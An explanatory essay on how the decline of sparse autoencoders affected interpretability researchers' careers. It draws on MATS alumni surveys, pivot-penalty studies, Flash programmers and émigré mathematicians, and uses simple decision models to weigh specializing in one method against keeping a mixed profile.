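Subhash Kantamneni was less exposed to SAEs than his best-known paper suggests. ML Anthology lists five of his publications from 2023 to 2025, and only one of them, which compares SAEs with baselines, is about SAEs. The others cover nuclear physics, how language models add numbers, how they model a simple physical system, and how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones. His SAE paper was critical of the method, so the decline of SAEs made it more valuable.

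In a post accompanying the paper on addition, Kantamneni said he was looking for full-time jobs. SCAI's *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025), a conference profile from April, reports that the University of California, Berkeley had accepted him for a doctorate. By August 2026 he was working at Anthropic. He and Joshua Engels, his coauthor on the SAE comparison, had also worked together on the paper about oversight, so their professional relationship extended beyond the method they were both known for.

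David Chanin stayed with SAEs. In 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data with known features. These features could occur together and form hierarchies, unlike those in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. The benchmark reproduced the poor probing results seen in real models. It also revealed a new fault in one flexible type of SAE, which could improve its reconstruction by exploiting interference between features without learning the true features.

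Chanin stayed with SAEs and still published. ML Anthology's *Chanin, David* lists SAE papers at two leading conferences in 2025. These papers are about faults in SAEs or ways of measuring them, so they did not depend on the method succeeding. He still has more to lose than Kantamneni if people stop using SAEs.

The fifth researcher, who had worked on the early experiments, joined the online discussion of Smith and colleagues' results. This person agreed that SAEs were underperforming relative to the field's investment, and reported having moved away from mechanistic interpretability toward evaluations and other work with model internals. The comment shows that at least one specialist acted on the negative evidence, but not how difficult the change was.

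### How typical are these careers?

All five remained visible because they continued to publish or comment. A fellow who left the field after failing to find another position would probably have no new papers and no profile on a new employer's website. Tracing where well-known SAE researchers went therefore misses many of the people for whom the change went badly.

Surveys can include some of those people. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, the last of which ended in 2023, and 72 replied, a response rate of 46 percent. Of those respondents, 49 percent had a job or internship in AI alignment or control and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78 percent, or about 56 people.

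The response rate implies about 157 alumni in total. The true share working in alignment could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the 85 who did not reply worked in it, to 90 percent, if all of them did. People who had left the field may have been less likely to answer.

Independent research can also be precarious. One respondent described it as grueling and lonesome. Another had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Fifty-four percent of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64 percent accepted an offer.

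These alumni were in programs that finished before or around the time *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, so the survey provides a baseline from before the rush into SAEs. Some newcomers struggled even when no popular method had just fallen from favor, so SAEs may not be to blame for every SAE researcher who failed to find a job.

A newer survey of MATS alumni covers the right cohorts but is harder to use. It received 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025, including 10 from people whose most recent program was winter 2023–24 or its extension and 23 from people whose most recent was summer 2024 or its extension. These two cohorts had about 153 fellows, so only around one in five replied. In the published table, 32 of these 33 respondents were at an AI safety organization, but the accompanying summary gives a range of 50 to more than 80 percent across cohorts, so the exact figure is unreliable.

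MATS warns that respondents were disproportionately successful or engaged with the program, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. The survey also came within about six months of the Google DeepMind team's March announcement, which may have been too soon to see the announcement's effect on people still in funded extensions. Neither survey reports separate results for SAE specialists, so their outcomes are unknown.

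Changing direction is also easier for senior researchers. When the Google DeepMind team did it, its members kept their salaries, colleagues and computers. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new idea is working, and drops it if there are no signs of progress. A salaried researcher can recover from several such failures in a row. Three would take up half of a fellow's 12-week program, and she may have to apply for her next position before she has any results in the new subject.

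### Demand for people who understand model internals

The people who did find work were looking in a growing market. Goodfire announces in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it has raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation and is growing quickly and hiring. It reports using interpretability to halve a language model's hallucinations, or false statements, and to find a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. Its customers and partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic.

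Goodfire's announcement is good news for people who can work with activations, but less clearly so for SAE specialists, because it describes a broad set of techniques for understanding, training and monitoring models. It also reflects what investors expect, which may differ from what customers will pay for. Goodfire says it has recruited from leading AI companies and top research universities, but gives no figures for junior positions.

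SAEs have had some direct commercial value too. As a consultant from September 2024 to January 2025, Karvonen used SAE steering to stop a startup's model from producing unwanted code, and he reports that it convincingly beat the baseline methods. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the result but consider the setting fairly niche because it involved simple concepts that an SAE could easily capture. Even after the negative CHIVE results, Karvonen and colleagues wrote that Anthropic frequently uses SAEs and similar tools to assess new models.

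Employment figures from a hiring boom understate how much a failed method can harm its specialists' careers. Suppose a specialist would have had three job offers if SAEs had succeeded, but now has one. She accepts it, and a survey counts her as employed in either case, although she lost the chance to choose a better position. If the market later stops growing, people with the same skills and records may get no offers.

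The market was also harder for newcomers to enter than its growth suggests. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 described a shortage of senior researchers to supervise others. Organizations had money to hire but not enough time to train people, so they were extremely selective about junior candidates. They especially valued research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. SAE projects probably gave fellows uneven practice at this. A fellow who carried out her mentor's idea for a new penalty got less practice than one who had to decide whether SAEs were worth using.

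AI may also make some transferable skills less valuable. The organizations in the MATS interviews expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work. CHIVE already automates part of what an interpretability researcher does. Its agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior, and a separate AI judge assesses how well the results support the agent's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues used it for thousands of investigations. The skill of designing causal experiments may carry over almost perfectly from SAEs to other topics, but newcomers who can only run experiments that others designed will increasingly compete with software.

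## What happened to specialists elsewhere when their tools or findings failed?

Researchers have better records of the losses from changing direction for some other groups than for SAE specialists. They have tracked scientists who relied on papers that journals later retracted, programmers who specialized in Adobe Flash before Apple rejected it, and American mathematicians whose fields suddenly filled with Soviet émigrés. The average losses were mostly modest, but some people lost much more than others, and some of the data leave out anyone who gave up altogether.

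### What a change of direction costs a scientist

The broadest evidence comes from Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*. They found that the further a paper departs from its authors' recent work, the less likely it is to become highly cited. To measure the departure, they looked at which journals a researcher cites. Let u list how often each journal appears in the references of the researcher's papers from the previous three years, and let v be the same list for a new paper. Then

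pivot size = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It equals 1 if the researcher cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 0 if none of the journals overlap, so pivot size runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cited three journals 30, 10 and 0 times. A new paper that cites them 10, 30 and 0 times has a pivot size of 0.4, and one that cites them 0, 10 and 30 times has a pivot size of 0.9.

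Three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the scale. One had already studied related viruses in bats and camels, and scored 0.18. Another had worked on immune responses to HIV and influenza before turning to a COVID-19 vaccine, and scored 0.51. The third had modeled patterns of urban crime before forecasting the epidemic, and scored 0.95.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the most cited 5 percent from its field and year. Among 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, 7.4 percent of those with the smallest pivots were high-impact, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest. The true gap is probably wider, because papers with large pivots are also harder to publish. Almost all preprints from 2015 to 2018 with the smallest pivots were later published, compared with only about two thirds of those with the largest.

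Part of this gap reflects who pivots. People who often change subject may have less funding or weaker collaborators, and their papers might do worse even if they kept to one subject. Comparing each researcher's papers only with that person's other papers removes any such difference that stays fixed over a career. In a sample of papers from 2005 to 2010, Hill and colleagues found that moving from one end of the scale to the other lowered the chance of a high-impact paper by 7.5 percentage points when they compared different people, 4.1 points when they compared papers by the same person, and 3.1 points when those papers were also in the same journal. Papers in the same journal reach similar readers, so an unfamiliar audience may account for some of the penalty, but probably not most of it.

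In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version of the paper questioned the use of journals instead of fields, and suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the pivot penalty. The penalty still appears when the researchers use 154 fields in place of journals, and when they count citations over two, five or ten years.

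The measure is weaker for computer science, which includes most SAE research. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and databases treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal, so someone who works on the same topic every year can seem to be pivoting. Larger pivots were associated with slightly more high-impact papers in three small computing fields, although the larger computing fields show the usual penalty. A specialist who moves from SAEs to linear probes still works with activations and reads many of the same papers, so her actual change of direction is probably small, regardless of how the formula would score it.

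### Scientists who relied on retracted papers

Even comparing one person's papers can mislead, because a scientist might choose to change subject when her work is already going badly. A retraction gives scientists a reason to switch that has little to do with their own abilities, so Hill and colleagues used 13,455 retracted papers as a natural experiment. This is the closest large-scale analogue to what happened to SAE specialists.

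The study excluded the researchers who wrote the retracted papers, since a retraction can damage them directly. It followed 164,988 researchers who had cited one of the papers before its retraction, and compared them with 162,793 who had cited other papers from the same journal and year and had been publishing at a similar rate. The estimated effect was the change in the affected group minus the change in the comparison group. For example, if the share of high-impact papers fell from 6.0 to 5.2 percent in the affected group and from 6.0 to 5.6 percent in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be a loss of 0.4 percentage points.

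| Researchers affected | Number | Change in pivot size | Change in chance of a high-impact paper | Change in citations, as a share of the field's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited a retracted paper at least once | 164,988 | +0.025 | −0.4 points | −4.1% |
| Cited a retracted paper at least twice | 18,505 | +0.037 | −0.7 points | −6.1% |
| Repeatedly cited a psychology paper that failed to replicate | 843 | +0.014 | −1.5 points | −6.7% |

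Affected researchers changed direction only slightly after a retraction. The increase of 0.025 in their pivot size is 2.5 percent of the full scale. When scientists publish in a broad field that is new to them, their average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7, so the increase after a retraction was about an eighth as large. For researchers who had cited the retracted paper repeatedly, it was less than a fifth as large.

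The loss of impact was also small, and few people would notice it in their own careers. Hill and colleagues report that the chance of a paper being high-impact fell by 0.4 percentage points after a retraction, or by 0.7 points for researchers who had cited the retracted paper repeatedly. A researcher with the usual 5 percent chance could expect one high-impact paper in every 20. After a retraction she could expect 0.92, or 0.86 if she had cited the retracted paper repeatedly.

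These figures may understate the harm, because a retraction can also reduce later citations to a researcher's older papers on the same topic. Her record before the retraction then looks worse, which hides part of the decline. When Hill and colleagues counted only the citations each paper received in its first two years, the measured losses grew to 0.7 points for everyone affected and 1.1 points for the repeat citers.

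More importantly, most of these people had little at stake. About nine in ten had cited the retracted paper only once, perhaps in passing, and even the repeat citers may have cited it only twice. A newcomer who has written two of her three papers on SAEs depends on them far more. The effects were larger among repeat citers, which suggests that losses rise with exposure, but no group in the study was nearly as exposed as she is.

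### Does pivoting cause the loss?

The loss was surprisingly large relative to the size of the move. Hill and colleagues used two-stage least squares, which in effect divides the change in impact by the change in pivot size. Among everyone who had cited a retracted paper, the chance of a high-impact paper fell by 0.004 and pivot size rose by 0.025, which gives a ratio of 0.16. If pivoting caused all of the harm, a move across the whole scale would lower the chance of a high-impact paper by about 16 percentage points, roughly four times the 4.1 points they found when they compared each researcher's papers with one another.

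Forced moves may go worse than chosen ones because people who choose to move can wait for a good opportunity. But a retraction may also harm specialists whether or not they move, since readers may lose interest in the topic or trust other papers on it less. The calculation would then wrongly attribute the losses of those who left to their decision to leave.

The psychology results make the second explanation more plausible. In 2015 a large collaboration reported that it had tried to repeat the findings of 100 psychology papers from 2008 and had failed for 64 of them. The 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited one of those 64 papers changed direction less than half as much as researchers who had repeatedly cited retracted papers, but their chance of a high-impact paper fell about twice as much. Taken literally, the same division implies that a complete change of direction would lower the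 chance by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is so imprecise that a much smaller effect would also fit the data. Even so, pivoting does not look like the only cause of the loss.

A failed replication is a better comparison for SAEs than a retraction, because it casts doubt on a finding but leaves the paper in the record, and other researchers can reasonably keep studying the question. But the sample is small. The 1.5-point loss has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, so the true effect may not be any larger than it was for retractions.

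### How closely do retractions resemble deprioritization?

A journal retracts a paper because readers should no longer rely on it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved its effort away from SAEs but kept them as one of its tools, and sound papers about SAEs are still sound. In this respect, SAE specialists should expect a milder loss than someone who had built equally heavily on a retracted paper.

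A retraction also affects far fewer people than the failure of a widely used method. The study has about a dozen affected researchers for each retracted paper, and most of their colleagues and potential employers had no stake in that paper. An affected scientist could join a neighboring project without competing with dozens of others, so the study provides very little evidence about crowding.

Newcomers are mostly missing from the data. Hill and colleagues included only researchers with at least five papers, because they needed earlier work to measure a pivot against. A fellow with one paper on SAEs would not qualify. The measured loss also covers only scientists who kept publishing after a retraction, since those who stopped add no later papers to the average.

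Citations are a poor measure of how well someone's life is going. A scientist whose next paper gets 6 percent fewer citations may earn the same salary and enjoy the new subject more, while another may write a highly cited paper after an anxious year on short grants. For an early-career researcher, the harm from a failed method is more likely to be a missed job offer or several months without income, and these figures don't measure either.

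### Is it easier to move early?

The evidence is mixed on whether young scientists, who have less invested in their first subject, pivot more easily. Hill and colleagues found a penalty at every career stage. When they compared different people, the penalty for a complete pivot was about 6.4 points at the start of a career and grew by about 0.1 points a year, reaching roughly 8.5 points after 20 years.

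When they compared people with themselves, the pattern reversed. The penalty was 5.0 points for scientists in their first three years, 3.7 points in years four to nine, and 3.1 points after that. These differences could be due to chance. Everyone in this comparison had published exactly five papers in the previous three years, an unusually high number for a beginner. The safest reading is that being new offers no clear protection.

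In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied an even earlier stage, using 171,347 doctoral applications to a large public research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 percent of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. Among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15 percent. By comparison, taking part in an undergraduate research program was associated with an 8.1-point higher chance.

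After admission, students who had made an average-sized change were also about 11 percent less likely to graduate at any given time than those who had made none. They published about as much as the others, however, and their papers received about as many citations. Xiang and colleagues found no reliable evidence that exceptional successes that might have made up for these disadvantages were more common among students who had changed.

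Changing discipline is usually a bigger step than changing alignment methods, so these small penalties are mildly reassuring. But the applicants had chosen to move, and their old fields had not declined. Some applicants also had a reference from someone in the new field. Their admission penalty was about three quarters smaller, though on the main measure this difference could have been due to chance. A displaced SAE specialist whose mentor is known only for SAEs might not have such a reference.

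### Programmers after the decline of Flash

Citations reveal little about pay and working hours, but records from freelance programmers include both. On April 29, 2010, Steve Jobs, then head of Apple, announced that the company's phones and tablets would not support Flash, a popular set of tools for making online games, advertisements and applications. Horton and Tambe (2025), in *The Death of a Technical Skill*, studied what happened next on an online marketplace for freelance work. Their 2020 working paper describes the study's design in detail.

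Flash is an attractive comparison for SAEs because it still worked when one powerful organization, Apple, turned away from it. Many programmers thought Apple's technical arguments were a pretext. Learning Flash properly could take months or years, so its specialists had a real investment of time to lose. Between 2010 and 2015, the number of Flash jobs posted on the marketplace fell by more than 80 percent.

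Hourly wages for Flash work held up even as jobs disappeared. The number of applicants per job stayed roughly constant, and employers did not find the jobs easier to fill. Programmers had begun leaving early, and departures peaked about five months after the announcement, when there was still plenty of Flash work. Those who remained active increased their Flash work from about 40 hours a month to nearly 60.

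Horton and Tambe compared 1,397 programmers who had done some Flash work with 1,342 who had done none, matching the groups on earnings, hours, wages, time on the platform and number of job applications. The Flash group's average hourly wage across all kinds of work did not fall, but its members worked about 10 percent fewer hours. The estimated drop in hours for someone who had worked only with Flash was about 20 percent. At an unchanged wage, that specialist would have earned roughly a fifth less on the platform. She also sent about 10 percent more applications, often for jobs unlike those she had done before.

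Outcomes varied widely around these averages. Horton and Tambe estimated each programmer's age from the year they left school. The oldest third lost both wages and hours, while the youngest third, if anything, gained. Programmers who knew HTML5, which was replacing Flash, worked more hours afterwards, and those who knew general programming languages such as Java or C++ earned higher wages. Those whose listed skills were mostly other Adobe products lost hours. They had several skills, but those skills depended on the same company, much as a researcher who knows five SAE designs still depends on SAEs.

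### Why Flash wages held up

Horton and Tambe explain the stable wages with a model in which workers value a job partly for the experience it gives them. Suppose an experienced worker produces 1 unit an hour and a beginner produces y, less than 1. A beginner has two periods to work, and Flash will disappear after the first. Let w₁ be the Flash wage per unit, w₂ the wage with other tools, and β the weight the beginner gives to income in the second period.

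If she starts with Flash, she earns yw₁ now and must begin again with another tool later, which is worth βyw₂ to her. If she starts with the other tool, she earns yw₂ now, and as an experienced worker later she earns an amount worth βw₂. The choices are equally attractive when

w₁/w₂ = 1 + β(1 − y)/y

If y is 0.8 and β is 0.9, Flash work has to pay 22.5 percent more than other work to attract a newcomer. An experienced Flash programmer in her last period will stay as long as Flash pays at least 80 percent of the other wage, because she would be a beginner anywhere else. So as demand falls, newcomers stay away and those with long careers ahead leave, which shrinks the supply of Flash workers and supports the wage. The published version of *The Death of a Technical Skill* likewise concludes that the future value of a skill is a kind of hidden pay that can vanish overnight even if wages don't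 change.

The programmers' own accounts fit this explanation. In 2017 Horton and Tambe surveyed 186 former Flash developers who were still active on the platform, and about 65 percent had switched mostly or entirely to other technologies. They had learned mainly by taking paid work, and far more of them relied on learning new skills than on using old ones. On average, they said they bid about 40 percent lower for work that used a new skill. About 30 percent said their Flash wages had fallen significantly, even though the average was stable.

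SAE specialists would find this route harder. A programmer can take a small job in an unfamiliar language, finish it in a few weeks and show the result to the next client. A researcher who moves to a new topic may need months to produce a paper, and she can't offer an employer a discount on her first result. Programmers in the Flash group had also spent, on average, only about a quarter of their hours on Flash, so most already had other work to expand.

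How easily specialists can switch also depends on the size of the neighboring market. More than 250,000 people had applied for work on the platform by the time of Apple's announcement, and fewer than 2,000 of them had worked with Flash. The rest of the market could absorb the Flash workers without a noticeable effect on wages. Alignment has far fewer jobs outside SAEs, and its newcomers apply to a small number of employers.

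### Mathematicians in crowded fields

When specialists move into a small job market, they affect the people already working there. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, about a third of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Cognitive Mobility*, used this influx to study how American mathematicians chose their topics. Soviet mathematics was concentrated in certain fields, such as differential equations, so Americans in those fields suddenly had many new competitors, while others had hardly any.

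Americans moved away from the fields the émigrés had crowded, even though the Americans' theorems were still true and the émigrés brought new ideas that could have made those fields more attractive. Mathematicians who had started in one of the ten main Soviet fields wrote about 30 to 35 percent of their later papers outside those fields in the 1980s, and about 50 percent by 2005. Their chance of writing outside their original group of fields rose by about 12 percentage points more than it did for mathematicians who had started elsewhere. The share of American mathematicians who wrote their first paper in one of the Soviet fields also fell, from 32.0 percent before 1992 to 25.1 percent afterwards.

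These movements don't reveal how much everyone lost. In Borjas and Doran's model, g is the change in the value of a mathematician's work in her present field, and C is the cost of moving. She leaves only if

g < −C

If a specialist would lose 10 units by changing field and 8 by staying in a crowded one, she stays and is 8 units worse off. A count of people who changed field would not include her. Similarly, an SAE researcher who keeps using the method may still believe in it, or she may have lost a great deal and expect to lose even more by switching.

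Mathematicians who entered a new field took longer to produce their next paper than those who stayed in a familiar one. Experienced and highly productive mathematicians moved less readily than younger or less productive ones. The productive ones were delayed less when they did move, so Borjas and Doran think they had more to gain from the émigrés' ideas. In an earlier study, Borjas and Doran had found that the influx of émigrés significantly reduced the output of the Americans who competed with them.

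The delay before the next paper also grew for those who faced the most competition from the émigrés. Borjas and Doran suggest that congestion may explain this, because many people from one narrow area were trying to enter another at the same time. Something similar could happen if a cohort of SAE specialists all turned to linear probes or evaluations. The growth in alignment jobs would reduce the effect, but the shortage of experienced supervisors would make it worse. Researchers already working on those topics would suffer too, even if they had never trained an SAE.

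## Should a newcomer still specialize in one method?

Specialists in other fields who lost a tool or a finding mostly recovered, though with some setbacks. A newcomer choosing her first topic has to weigh the risk of similar setbacks against what she would gain if the method lasts. She can specialize, building most of her early record on one method, or develop a mixed profile, doing smaller projects with several methods and becoming less expert in each.

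### What a specialist gains

Someone who has used a method for a year knows which results to distrust and can start a new project without first learning the tools. This is consistent with Hill and colleagues' finding that papers do better when they stay close to their authors' recent work.

A record concentrated on one method is also easy for employers to judge. Nanda describes hiring as an uncertain bet made with little information, and advises applicants to provide evidence that is hard to fake. An employer who doesn't know the applicant can probably learn more from several connected papers than from the same number of unrelated ones, because the later papers show whether the applicant learned from the earlier ones.

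People who join a field early gain the most. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Nanda attributed his own rise mostly to luck. He had entered mechanistic interpretability when it was exciting but tiny, and about four years later, at 26 and without a doctorate, he was leading Google DeepMind's team. He said people who join a fast-growing field can become some of its most experienced members extremely quickly, for reasons that have little to do with how good they are.

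Suppose a field doubles every year and nobody leaves. After four years, only one member in 16 has been there that long. If the field grows by 10 percent a year instead, about two in three have. Mechanistic interpretability was closer to the first case. In a second 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, the host, Rob Wiblin, estimated that the field had grown from a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years.

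Nanda's career is weaker evidence for specializing immediately than it first appears. Introducing him on the podcast AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan said that Nanda had done a variety of research internships before joining Anthropic to work on interpretability, so he had tried several things before committing. His example is also subject to selection, because interviewers seldom ask about the careers of people who committed just as early to fields that stayed small.

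### Late entrants and bad news

A late entrant gains less from a method's rise but loses about as much when it declines. Someone who began working on SAEs in late 2023 had more than a year to publish before Google DeepMind's negative results, while someone who began in January 2025 had about two months. The later entrant also faced more competitors and had fewer obvious projects to choose from, and her SAE papers lost value at the same time as everyone else's.

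Specialists may also be slow to accept that their method is failing. Nanda warns that novices often become convinced of a research direction well before they learn to doubt bad ideas. He thinks they can learn from pursuing such a conviction once or twice and finding that it was wrong. He also considers a mentor who presses a newcomer to change direction extremely valuable. But a mentor whose own reputation depends on the method may not see the problem any sooner than the newcomer does.

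A committed specialist can change his mind, as Nanda did. He told 80,000 Hours that he had moved "from idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism", and called himself a big convert to probes, which he described as really simple and really boring. His full account of how a small network does modular addition, one of his best-known results, had encouraged the ambition he later gave up. But the change took several years, and by the end he was leading a team at Google DeepMind, a much safer position than a newcomer's.

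### A worked decision

Suppose that a specialist's career is worth 10 units if her method stays in demand and 4 if it doesn't. A mixed profile is worth 7 or 6, because someone who knows the method slightly gains a little from its success. Let p be the chance that the method stays in demand. The expected values are

specialist: 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

mixed profile: 7p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + p

Specializing is better when 4 + 6p is greater than 6 + p, which happens when p exceeds 0.4. A newcomer with these payoffs can therefore reasonably specialize in a method that will probably fail, as long as its chance of success is above 40 percent.

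Crowding raises the threshold. If dozens of other specialists will be looking for work at the same time, the bad outcome might be worth 2 instead of 4. The specialist's expected value becomes 2 + 8p, and p must exceed 4/7, or about 0.57, for specializing to be the better choice. At a 50 percent chance of success, specializing is worth 7 to a lone specialist but only 6 to one among many, compared with 6.5 for a mixed profile.

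In an expected value, a gain of 2 units counts the same wherever it occurs. But someone with no savings may care much more about the difference between 2 and 4, which could decide whether she stays in the field, than about the difference between 8 and 10. A common way to represent this is to replace each payoff with its logarithm, so that every doubling counts the same. The table gives the thresholds with and without this adjustment, and adds a late entrant whose good outcome is worth 8 instead of 10.

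| Chance the method needs | Bad outcome worth 4 | Bad outcome worth 2 | Worth 4, risk-averse | Worth 2, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early entrant | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Late entrant | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

These payoffs are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the newcomer's circumstances. An early entrant with savings can reasonably specialize in a method that is more likely than not to fail. A late entrant to a crowded method who can't afford a bad year needs to be almost certain that the method will work, and few methods in a young field justify that much confidence.

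She should estimate p for the time when she will next look for work. A method may work well and still go out of fashion, or keep employing people after its weaknesses become known. Suppose a method has a 30 percent chance of losing favor each year. The chance that it is still in demand is 70 percent after one year, 49 percent after two and 34 percent after three. With a threshold of 0.4, an early entrant could commit to it for two years but not for three. If crowding raises the threshold to 0.57, she could commit for only one.

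These figures support choosing a method one project at a time. A newcomer can go deep enough into a method to write a good paper, then choose again before she starts a second. She loses some of the specialist's advantage, but she doesn't have to predict which methods will matter in three years.

### Nanda's advice to newcomers

In September 2025, Nanda recommended a similar approach for people entering mechanistic interpretability. He suggested they spend at most a month of full-time work on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they can attempt more ambitious research in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they should by default move to something else unless the project looks truly promising.

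The basics include linear probes and SAEs, but Nanda tells newcomers that they only need to write code that uses an SAE, not learn to train one. This limits their risk, because knowing how to use one remains useful even if researchers end up using SAEs only for exploration.

Nanda also warned newcomers about fads, which he described as lines of research that are very popular for about a year, make some progress, turn out to have many limitations and then lose the field's attention. A newcomer reading the old papers may still find them exciting and not realize that the field has moved on. He often sees newcomers working on older topics that he no longer considers productive.

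He described incremental SAE research as the tail end of the latest fad, and admitted that this was probably more controversial than his older examples. By incremental research he meant small improvements to the architecture, first demonstrations that SAEs could be applied to something, and papers that picked a practical task and tried SAEs on it. He included some of his own papers. In his view, this work made sense while SAEs might still have transformed the field and each paper taught people something new, but that time had passed.

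Despite his warning, Nanda encouraged several kinds of SAE work: meaningfully different ways of learning a dictionary, fixes for conceptual faults, and projects that used SAEs to investigate something mysterious. He objected to projects motivated only by the question "what if we used SAEs for X?" He also told readers who disagreed with him to go ahead, since he might be wrong.

Part of Nanda's advice could encourage crowding. Because choosing good problems takes years to learn, he suggests that newcomers start by slightly extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor. If many of them extend the same popular paper, they will crowd into one topic. Nanda says they needn't worry about fads during throwaway projects but should avoid them once the work becomes serious. In a short fellowship, however, the practice project often becomes the paper, so the fellow never gets to the stage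 of choosing more carefully.

He also told people motivated by safety to consider more neglected areas. He named AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that might be working against its users, and scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems on tasks that are hard for people to check. A newcomer to a neglected area has a better chance of being early, but risks the area staying small.

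### Can a newcomer recognize a fad in time?

Recognizing a fad early would help a specialist a lot. If it let her change direction soon enough to raise her bad outcome from 4 to 5.5, specializing would be the better choice whenever p exceeded 0.14.

People expressed doubts about SAEs from the start. In the online discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, held soon after the first dictionary results, one participant thought that current work seemed very far from being useful and failed to explain much of models' performance. But the same participant had become somewhat more optimistic because of the dictionary results, and acknowledged that a new field can slowly become useful. A newcomer who read this carefully would have learned that the method was risky, as most new methods are.

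Expert opinion may not help her much either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed about which of two was better only 53 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss. Agreement rose to 68 percent after they had talked in pairs and when they felt strongly confident. It reached 77 percent on a final set in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Judging a proposal differs from judging a whole method, but the result suggests that a newcomer who asks two senior researchers whether a topic is promising may get different answers. She should ask for their reasons and give more weight to large differences of opinion than to small ones.

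Evidence about the method itself is more useful. Several warning signs were visible in SAE research, or would have been if somebody had run the right test.

| Warning sign | How it appeared with SAEs | What a newcomer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Papers lack a strong baseline | A better probe removed more than half of an apparent SAE advantage | Spend a few days improving the simplest alternative |
| Progress means a better score on the training objective | Newer designs reconstructed activations better but brought no clear gain in probing | Ask what a better score would let somebody do |
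| Researchers start with the method and then look for a problem | Papers tried SAEs on a task to see what would happen | Look for users who had the problem first |
| Results depend on familiar data | An item for "living room" missed the same phrase in French | Repeat the test on data from another source |
| A partly random version does almost as well | Random baselines nearly matched trained SAEs on several scores | Replace learned parts with random values and test again |

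The amount of follow-up work is a poor guide to whether a method is sound. *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, an online critique of the field, proposes that a sound research framework should be easy to build on, for example by leading to useful applications or very informative experiments. SAEs were easy to build on, as dozens of papers showed, but a fad would also attract many follow-up papers. Useful applications and informative experiments are harder to produce, so they are better evidence that a method is sound.

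Missing baselines are probably the best sign for a newcomer to look for, because she can often run them herself. They need to be strong, since even Kantamneni and Engels were too optimistic about SAEs until they improved theirs. If a method beats its first baseline, she should strengthen the baseline and compare again before building a second paper on the method.

Any of these signs can be a false alarm, since a new method may lose to a mature one at first and overtake it later. Suppose that 30 of every 100 new methods last, and that early papers lack strong baselines for 12 of those 30 and for 56 of the 70 that fade. A method with this warning sign then has an 18 percent chance of lasting (12 out of 68), while a method without it has a 56 percent chance (18 out of 32). In the worked decision, a 56 percent chance is enough for an early entrant whose bad outcome is worth 4, but it is just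 below the 57 percent threshold for the crowded case.

A careful newcomer in early 2024 could probably have seen that SAEs were risky, but she couldn't have known that they would disappoint. Google DeepMind's team, with much more experience and computing power, didn't reach that conclusion until March 2025. Nanda's warning to newcomers came six months after that, too late for most people who had joined during the boom. The signs are therefore more useful for helping a newcomer limit a commitment than for helping her decide whether to make one.

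### How AI research agents change the choice

AI tools make it easier to enter a new subject and leave an old one. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that language models are very good at lowering barriers to entry, and that anyone trying to get into a field without them is making a mistake. He also noticed a striking improvement among his MATS fellows over six months, and attributed a good part of it to better language models.

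When methods are easy to learn, a specialist can recover more easily if hers fails, but her expertise is also less scarce while the method is popular. In the worked decision, raising the bad outcome from 4 to 5 lowers the threshold for specializing from 0.40 to 0.25, while reducing the good outcome from 10 to 8 raises it to 0.67. Both changes together raise it from 0.40 to 0.50, so specializing is slightly harder to justify even though changing direction is easier.

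Method-specific coding is probably losing value fastest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measured how the company's coding agents affect its own research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents completed 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. In a survey of 101 people in the same report, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

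Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Researchers who collect activations from very large models have to work with similar software, so this engineering skill may stay scarce for longer than the ability to write a standard SAE training script.

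Debugging knowledge is also becoming less valuable. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report (September 2026). A specialist who was useful because she knew why other people's runs failed now competes with AI models that are always available.

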